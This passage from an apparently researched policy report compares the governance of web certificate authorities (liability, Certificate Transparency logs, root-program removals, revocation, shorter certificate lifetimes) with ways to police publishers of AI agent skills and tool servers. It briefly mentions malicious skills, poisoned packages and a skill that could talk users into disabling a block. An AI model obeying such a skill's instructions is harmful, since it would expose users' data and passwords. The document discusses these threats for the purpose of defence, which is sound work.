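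### Warranties for people who never asked for one

On paper, visitors have rights against authorities. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers, sets the industry's basic rules. The rules require an authority to promise relying parties, such as visitors, that it checked who controlled the web address. An authority that followed the rules may limit what it owes if the promise is wrong. For "extended validation" certificates, which identify the company behind a site, the limit cannot be lower than $2,000 per relying party per certificate.

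Some authorities also advertise warranties of more than $1 million with their certificates. These typically cover website visitors, not the customer who bought the certificate, against losses caused by the authority wrongly identifying the site's owner. The visitor may have to show that the loss came from a card payment on that site and that they had followed the authority's terms for relying on certificates, which hardly any visitor has read. The legal scholars Steven Roosa and Stephen Schultze criticised such terms in 2010 for trying to bind people who had never seen them.

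There is no public record of an authority paying a visitor under one of these warranties. Authorities may rarely identify the wrong owner, but DigiNotar's case suggests another reason, which is that the warranties cover an authority's honest mistakes, while most of the danger comes from forgeries. DigiNotar's false certificates were for Google, which was not its customer, and an intruder had created them, so a warranty that came with the certificates DigiNotar sold would probably not have applied. The same goes for a certificate that a stranger forged with one of eMudhra's keys.

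### The EU's liability rule

European law goes further in the 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers trust services, including website certificates and electronic signatures. Under Article 13, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the regulation is liable to anyone who suffers damage as a result, including website visitors who have no contract with it.

Courts presume that a qualified provider, one that has passed an official assessment and appears on a public list, was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. For other providers, the victim has to prove fault. Qualified providers must also have enough money or insurance to cover their liability, which reduces the judgment-proof problem. Providers can limit their liability by telling customers in advance about restrictions on a certificate's use, as long as third parties can see those restrictions too.

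Suppose the translator in Hamburg had lost the €8,000 from her bank account because a criminal used a false certificate to pose as her bank. The Product Liability Directive excludes that loss. Under eIDAS, she could claim it if German law allows compensation for such losses. She would not have to prove the authority's carelessness if it was a qualified provider, but she would still have to show that a false certificate caused the loss. Browsers don't normally keep copies of the certificates they accept, and a phishing email or a poisoned skill would explain the loss just as well. A bank might have the evidence, but she would depend on its willingness to look for it.

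The 2024 amendments to eIDAS require member states to set maximum fines of at least €5 million for providers that break the rules. They also require browsers to recognise qualified website certificates. Browser makers and hundreds of researchers objected that this could force browsers to keep accepting a certificate authority they considered unsafe. The final text lets browsers take precautions when they have serious security concerns, but they must notify public authorities. Distrust by browsers has been the penalty that certificate authorities feared. If the law weakened that deterrent, fines and damages would have to replace it, and no visitor is known to have collected damages for a false website certificate under eIDAS.

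### Certificates as insurance policies

If an authority's liability rarely leads to payment, an insurance contract could make payment automatic. *Certificates-as-an-Insurance* (Matsumoto and Reischuk, 2015) proposed that a certificate should work like an insurance policy, with the issuer owing the site owner money if somebody obtained a false certificate for the site. A careless issuer would have to charge more to cover its claims, so its higher prices would alert customers to poor quality that they cannot see now.

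*IKP* (2017), by the same two researchers, describes how to run such a scheme on the Ethereum blockchain. A site publishes a policy that lists, for example, which authorities may sign for it. Authorities deposit money in advance. Anyone who finds a certificate that breaks the site's policy can submit it to a smart contract, which pays both the site owner and the finder out of the responsible authority's deposit.

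This suits certificates better than it would suit agent components, because the false certificate is itself the evidence. Only the holder of the authority's key could have signed it. Ethereum penalises its validators on similar evidence when they sign contradictory messages.

eMudhra's keys expose two problems with the idea. Once a key is public, the signature no longer shows who made it. A site owner could have used the number 4 to forge a certificate for their own site and claimed the payout. The insurer would also face claims from everywhere at once, since a forger can use one weak key against any address. If 30,000 site owners each claimed $1,000, the insurer would owe $30 million, more than most small authorities could cover. And the payouts would go to site owners, so a visitor whose password the forger had copied would still depend on the bank's goodwill. No browser or major authority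 has adopted the scheme.

### How far the comparison with publishers goes

Certificate authorities are much easier to discipline than component publishers, as the table shows.

| | Certificate authority | Publisher on an open marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | A few dozen organisations with known names and addresses | Thousands of accounts, many of them anonymous |
| Getting in | Audits and a public review that can take years | Sometimes only a week-old GitHub account |
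| Later checks | Yearly audits and public reports on failures | Mostly automated scans |
| Coming back after removal | Years, if at all | A few days with a new account |
| People at risk from one failure | Visitors to any website | People who install the component, and those whose data they hold |
| Evidence | A false certificate carries a signature | A theft may leave no trace |

Suppose an authority has to spend two years and $500,000 on audits before browsers accept its root. The audits work like Friedman and Resnick's dues, and the authority loses their benefit if browsers drop it. A petty criminal wouldn't spend that much to steal passwords worth $50 each. This probably explains why hardly any of the known cases involve an authority that set out to rob visitors. The attackers were outsiders, as at DigiNotar, and the authorities were careless or evasive. On ClawHub, by contrast, two accounts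 set up most of the malicious skills that one study confirmed. The history of certificate authorities is therefore much better evidence of how stakes affect careless publishers than of how they affect thieves.

The evidence that penalties prevent even carelessness is mixed. Certificate authorities had far more to lose than a typical component publisher and still made hundreds of errors. A publisher who faces a smaller penalty, and whose work nobody audits, is unlikely to be more careful.

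Agent users can protect themselves by choosing components carefully, because they depend only on the ones they install. Browser users depend on every authority on the browser's list, including those that no site they visit has ever used. The agent user's advantage shrinks with each installation, because a single bad component with full access can do as much damage as ten.

Applying the controls on certificate authorities to component publishers would be expensive. If an audit costs $50,000 a year, auditing 50 authorities costs $2.5 million, which their customers can easily bear. Auditing the 2,392 publishers in Pandey and colleagues' sample would cost about $120 million, and the median publisher had only one listing. A marketplace could afford such audits only for the few components that have many users or access to something valuable.

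## Detecting misconduct and withdrawing trust

Under the deterrence rule, a certificate authority with $50 million of future business to lose still gains from a breach worth $1 million if the chance of getting caught is below 2%. Since the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers have raised that chance by requiring authorities to publish the certificates they issue, and have found faster ways to withdraw trust. Some of these methods could also work for agent components.

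### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 nobody outside an authority could list the certificates it had signed. DigiNotar's false certificate came to light only because a user in Iran saw a warning. Google then proposed a system of public logs, and Chrome has demanded it for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. The project's website, Certificate Transparency, sets out the steps:

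1. A site owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the address.
2. The authority prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. This draft is necessary because the final certificate has to contain receipts from the logs, so the logs must see something first.
3. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each returns a signed and dated receipt, in which the log's operator promises to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
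4. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.
5. A visitor's browser checks the receipts along with the signature.
6. Monitors, which are programs that read the logs continually, alert site owners when a new certificate names their address.

Operators can add entries to a log but cannot change or delete them without being detected. The log's software computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one fingerprint covers everything. Changing an old entry would change that top fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of the original could prove that the history no longer matched. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular certificate is there.

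Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two receipts for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, and the receipts must come from at least two log operators. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required certificate authorities to log each precertificate before they issue the certificate.

If the logs raised the chance of detection from 1% to 50%, the authority with $50 million at stake would lose money on average from any breach worth less than $25 million. The logs also help careless authorities find their own mistakes. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the logs revealed problems at many authorities, some of which had not known about them.

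### What the logs miss

A certificate log shows that a certificate exists, but not whether the site owner requested it, so someone has to check. Cloudflare learned of Fina's unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 more than 18 months after the first one appeared, although few companies were better placed to notice, since it operates logs and offers monitoring to its customers.

Cloudflare's certificate alerts did not cover numeric addresses, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare also received too many routine alerts to review by hand, so it had not turned them on for all its domain names. Staff mishandled two outside reports of the certificates before a third, on a public mailing list, reached the right team. Cloudflare has since stopped alerting customers to certificates that it issued itself, according to its *Certificate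 Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Customers still have to turn the alerts on, and Cloudflare warns that they do not catch look-alike names such as cloudf1are.com.

A receipt is also only a promise that a certificate will be published. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that an authority and two log operators could together produce a certificate with valid receipts that never appears in public. Google is exploring a design called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the browser would receive proof that the certificate is already in a published list. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, the main reason for the change is that quantum-resistant signatures would make today's certificates too large.

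Finally, a log only records a false certificate. Under a draft of the logging standard by Laurie and colleagues, it is up to the people who find the certificate to ask the issuing authority to revoke it or ask root programs to remove the authority.

### Logs and signatures for components

A similar log for agent components would record a fingerprint of every version, and agents would refuse any version not in the log. A publisher who sent one version to reviewers and another to a chosen victim would then leave a trace. If a publisher deleted a package, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did, evidence that it had existed would remain in the log, though somebody would also have to keep a copy of the code.

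Much of the technology exists. Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. A developer, or the automated system that builds the software, signs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the account to a temporary key. The developer signs the release with that key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The developer's software then deletes the key, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

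npm has used Sigstore since 2023, and PyPI since 2024, for records that show which code repository and which build produced a package. Many tool servers reach users through these two registries, so some agent components already have such records. A rule that required them would have made the XZ Utils attack harder, because Jia Tan could not have kept part of the backdoor out of the public source code.

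The records are optional, however, and the software that installs packages usually accepts a version without one. The poisoned version of axios lacked the build record that earlier releases had, and npm installed it anyway. Skills use such records even less, since users often copy them straight from a code repository, and signing on ClawHub was still a proposal in May 2026. Certificate Transparency works because Chrome rejects certificates without receipts, but agent makers have not yet imposed a comparable rule. Plugin4Shell showed that several agents did not check that they had received the version they requested.

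A valid signature does not show that software is safe. In 2020 attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds's build system, and about 18,000 customers received a backdoored update with a genuine SolarWinds signature (Zeltser, 2026, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*). In 2023 the phone software company 3CX sent its customers an infected installer that it had signed itself, after an employee ran another company's signed but infected program.

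Remote tool servers are harder still, because their code runs on the publisher's computers and outsiders cannot fingerprint it. A log could at least record the descriptions the server sends to agents. Some security scanners already keep a fingerprint of each description and warn the user when the description changes.

### Who would notice a harmful component

Site owners know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one from a single log entry. An honest publisher could likewise recognise a false release after a hijack, because they know which ones they made. Publishers can already do this by monitoring Sigstore's log.

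When a component's publisher steals from its users, only the publisher is certain to know. Everyone else has to infer the theft from the code or its effects. Suppose each victim independently has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft and reporting it with enough evidence. With 2,000 victims, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 20 victims it is about 2%, and with a single targeted victim it is 0.1%.

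A log would give investigators the exact version to examine, though it would not make users more observant. It would also let researchers rescan old versions with better tools, or look for suspicious differences between releases, such as the extra line in postmark-mcp.

Marketplaces can also pay bounties to people who find malicious skills. If 0.3% of skills are malicious and checking each skill costs a researcher $20, finding a malicious one costs about $6,700 on average, so a $1,000 bounty would attract few people. If a scanner can narrow the search to a group in which 5% are malicious, the average cost falls to $400 and the same bounty is attractive.

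Users can benefit from other people's discoveries by waiting before they install new versions. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has a setting that blocks versions younger than a chosen age. A one-week delay would have avoided the poisoned versions of chalk, axios and LiteLLM, which were all removed within hours. Waiting also holds back urgent security fixes, and it does not help against software that behaves well for years before turning malicious, like ShadyPanda's extensions.

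### How a root program reaches a decision

Chrome's policy requires certificate authorities to report every rule breach, even one that seems harmless, in Mozilla's public bug tracker. They must have a full audit at least once a year and answer Google's questions within 14 days. In its *CABF F2F 62 Chrome Browser Update* (2024), Google told authorities that incident reporting should be "boring", meaning routine.

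Google then keeps a certificate authority only if its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. It measures value mainly by use, such as how many valid certificates the authority has on the web and how often Chrome relies on them, so a small authority has less value to offset its mistakes. Google has published no formula for the risk and judges it largely from the public reports. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, based the decision against Entrust on six months of these reports.

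According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, superficial explanations, repeated mistakes and broken promises count against a certificate authority. So does arguing that a rule violation had no effect on security, because the rules make no exception for harmless violations.

Using an authority's own reports against it could discourage it from reporting faults. The logs reduce this risk because outsiders may find a faulty certificate anyway, and the authority would then look worse for having kept quiet. They help less with faults that don't appear in the logs, such as poor security in an authority's offices.

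A 2026 case shows how public the process is. Chrome had told certificate authorities to remove a certain field from website certificates by June. The Greek academic authority HARICA changed its written policy to match, but issued certificates that still contained the field. It filed a public report that gave the date of the next update (HARICA, 2026). As in the earlier cases, site owners had to replace the certificates. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* told administrators at Czech universities and research institutes to do so quickly because the rules required revocation within five days.

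No agent marketplace is known to keep a comparable public record of publishers' mistakes. Such a record would help users tell a publisher who fixes a flaw within a day from one who ignores it for months. But it would suit companies with popular components better than hobbyists, who might stop publishing if they had to write a report on every bug.

### Removal in stages

When Google drops a certificate authority for repeated failures, Chrome usually continues to accept its older certificates. The browser rejects a certificate if the date on its earliest log receipt falls after the cut-off. Chrome uses the log's date because an authority can lie about when it signed a certificate. WoSign did this, according to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*.

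Google announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after 31 July. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) adds that companies can continue to trust the two authorities on their own computers. A root can be removed once the last of its old certificates has expired. Mozilla planned to stop trusting two Entrust roots for websites in April 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes*), about 17 months after Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates.

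Removing trust in a certificate authority in stages lets site owners replace certificates at their normal renewal date, but it also gives the authority time to sell its customer list. If the authority's business is worth $100 million, immediate removal might destroy all of that value. If staged removal lets the authority's owner sell to a rival for $60 million, the penalty is only $40 million.

Staged removal, the milder penalty, may still deter more than immediate removal because browser makers are more willing to use it. The authority expects to lose $10 million if they would impose immediate removal after 10% of serious breaches, but $24 million if they would impose staged removal after 60%.

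Chrome's policy also requires certificate authorities to give Google 30 days' notice of a sale, and they may not assume that the buyer inherits Chrome's trust. A marketplace with the same rule could have removed QuickLens's "featured" badge when the extension changed owners and held the new owner's first update for review.

The equivalent of staged removal for components is to block a publisher's new versions while leaving the reviewed ones available. This is a reasonable response to careless publishers, although it also blocks their fixes unless the marketplace lets those through. If a publisher is stealing from users, the existing versions may be the dangerous ones, so leaving them available is not appropriate.

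### Named owners

Excluding an authority works partly because it cannot easily return under another name, whereas a component publisher can. A verified domain name helps only a little, because a new domain may cost $10 a year.

Several projects now give AI agents verifiable names. The domain registrar GoDaddy, for example, runs an Agent Name Service that ties an agent's name to a web domain and records registrations in a public log. Domain owners could watch the log for agents that falsely use their names, just as site owners watch for false certificates. This would not catch look-alike domains such as the fake Paperclip project's. Another limit is that these schemes name agents and online services, whereas most skills are folders that people copy.

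A marketplace could require an identifier that is expensive to replace, such as a company registration, but only from publishers whose components have many users or can access valuable data.

### Why browsers stopped asking about revocation

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after a thief copies the site's private key. The authority adds the certificate to a signed list, but downloading these lists on every visit proved too slow for browsers. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows a Let's Encrypt list with 1,562 entries, which a browser could keep for nine days before fetching a new one.

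The next method let browsers ask the authority about a single certificate. If no answer came, browsers accepted the certificate. Rejecting it would have blocked people on hotel wifi, where the login page appears before the rest of the internet is available, and would have let an attacker take thousands of websites offline by overwhelming one authority's servers.

*No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains why checking online whether a certificate has been revoked is useless if the browser accepts the certificate when it gets no answer. An attacker needs control of the victim's connection to use a stolen certificate, and can use that control to block the query. An earlier post (ImperialViolet, 2012) compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The checks also revealed to certificate authorities which sites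 people were visiting. Chrome stopped making them in 2012, and Let's Encrypt, which had been receiving 340 billion queries a month, closed its service for answering them in 2025.

Browser makers now send lists of revoked certificates to the browser in advance. Chrome's list, CRLSets, contains revocations that Google considers important. Mozilla's OneCRL covers intermediate certificates, which are few but dangerous. CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for desktop users in Firefox 137, covers website certificates as well. Mozilla's *CRLite* gives these figures:

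| List | Size | Revoked certificates covered |
|---|---|---|
| All the authorities' own lists | 300 MB for one complete set | 4 million |
| Chrome's CRLSets | 600 kB | 35,000, or about 1% |
| Firefox's CRLite | 300 kB a day on average | 4 million |

Mozilla argues that a selective list is risky because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Google's short list was enough in the eMudhra case. Google says Chrome blocked the eight keys themselves, and therefore every certificate that used them, including those Sectigo had signed.

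### Certificates that expire sooner

A browser can enforce a certificate's expiry without a revocation list, because it only has to check the date. In April 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit drops to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). If a thief steals a certificate's key at a random moment in its life, the certificate will have about 199 days left on average under the old limit and about 24 under the new one.

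The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that letting certificates expire is far more reliable than revoking them, because revocation depends on several parties acting in time. Site owners will have to replace certificates about eight times a year, so most will need software to do it. Chrome's policy requires every certificate authority to support automatic renewal from March 2027.

The new 47-day limit on certificates would not have stopped a thief with one of eMudhra's keys. The keys belonged to intermediate certificates that would have been valid until 2040, so the thief could have signed a new certificate whenever the last one expired. Google is exploring shorter lifetimes for intermediates too.

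### Software that receives no list

Much software outside browsers receives none of these lists, so its makers had to release new versions after the eMudhra case. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists updates for Go, Node.js, pip and uv, among others. Pip and uv install Python packages, including many tool servers.

Outdated lists of approved logs can also cause apps to reject good certificates. Chrome avoids this by no longer requiring receipts if it has received no new list for 70 days. Some other apps copied the list once and never updated it. DigiCert told customers that Google planned to break these apps deliberately, for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026, so that their developers would notice the problem before the apps failed permanently.

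### Recalling installed components

Langley's argument against revocation checks has an exception for signed programs, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually does not control the victim's connection and so cannot block the check. The same is true of most people who publish malicious skills, so an agent that asked a recall service about each component would usually get an answer. The check would be worth having even if the agent ran components anyway when the service was down.

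Some software can already be recalled after installation. Chrome can disable extensions that Google has identified as malware, and VS Code uninstalls extensions on Microsoft's block list. npm and PyPI remove malicious packages from their registries, but copies on users' computers stay there. Public databases list many of these packages (OSV listed postmark-mcp, for example), and a user who runs a scanner may get a warning.

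Skills have no common recall list, so an agent may keep following a skill that ClawHub has deleted. Such a list would be a small download. A standard fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so listing the 6,637 skills that VirusTotal classed as malicious would take about 212 kB, less than Firefox downloads each day for CRLite, its system for checking revoked certificates.

Matching fingerprints is easy to evade, however, because changing one letter of a skill changes its fingerprint, and attackers already publish many slightly different copies. If publishers signed their skills, an agent could block everything from one signer, as Chrome blocked everything that used eMudhra's keys. The attacker would then need a new identity for each batch of copies.

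A recall also comes too late for users whose passwords have already been stolen, so the notice should tell them which passwords to change. Malware with the user's permissions may be able to switch off the check for recalled components, so the agent's maker should run that check where components cannot reach it.

### Approvals that expire

A marketplace's approval of a component usually has no end date. The skill AIR used in its experiment was still in the collection three months after AIR explained the trick. If the approval had lapsed after 30 days, someone would have had to decide to renew it for the skill to stay.

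Renewing a certificate takes little work because a computer can check who controls a web address, but reviewing a component is expensive. At $500 a review, renewal every 47 days would cost about $3,900 a year per component. A marketplace could run simple checks often and save the full review for new versions. It could check whether the publisher still answers messages, whether the outside pages that a skill relies on have changed, and whether a server still starts. Many of the servers that Afsar tried would not start.

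Expiry would also remove good components whose volunteer authors were ill or on holiday. A warning and a grace period would help, and users could keep using an expired component that cannot access anything sensitive.

### Who can exclude, and what limits them

Google's *Apply for Inclusion* says that Google adds and removes certificate authorities "at its sole discretion". Google has a commercial interest in these decisions because it runs an authority of its own. Microsoft also runs both an authority and a root program. When Microsoft reported in Mozilla's tracker that its authority would miss a revocation deadline, a commenter asked how it expected to remain trusted after Entrust's removal, which had begun with a similar failure.

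Several things limit the power of root programs. Each program decides separately, so an authority that loses the trust of one may keep that of others. Fina was on Microsoft's list but not on Apple's, Google's or Mozilla's. The programs cite public reports in their decisions, and outsiders can check those reports. Changes to the industry's common rules need two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers. For the 47-day limit, 25 authorities and all four browser makers voted in favour, five authorities abstained and none voted against.

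Authorities have also persuaded Google to remove roots after 15 years instead of the seven it first proposed. But Google can impose stricter rules than the common ones, as it did with the field that led to HARICA's error, and few authorities can do without Chrome. According to CESNET, the four browser makers mainly control the forum that sets the common rules. An excluded authority can object in public, but the courts are the only independent body that would hear an appeal.

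The makers of popular agents could gain similar power if they maintained recall lists and refused unsigned components. Some also publish components that compete with outsiders' components, so users might suspect them of excluding a rival for convenience.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove what someone has published, and larger platforms must also handle complaints. An agent maker could go further by publishing each exclusion with the version's fingerprint and the evidence, once that was safe, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Blocking the component at once and hearing the appeal afterwards would protect users, but an honest publisher blocked by mistake would lose sales until the ruling.

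Users could also keep the right to override a block, as companies can with Chrome's list of certificate authorities. That protects them from an agent maker that abuses its power, but a malicious skill could persuade people to switch off the block. The maker could let a company's administrator override it, and require anyone else to do so outside the conversation with the agent, where a skill's instructions cannot change the setting.
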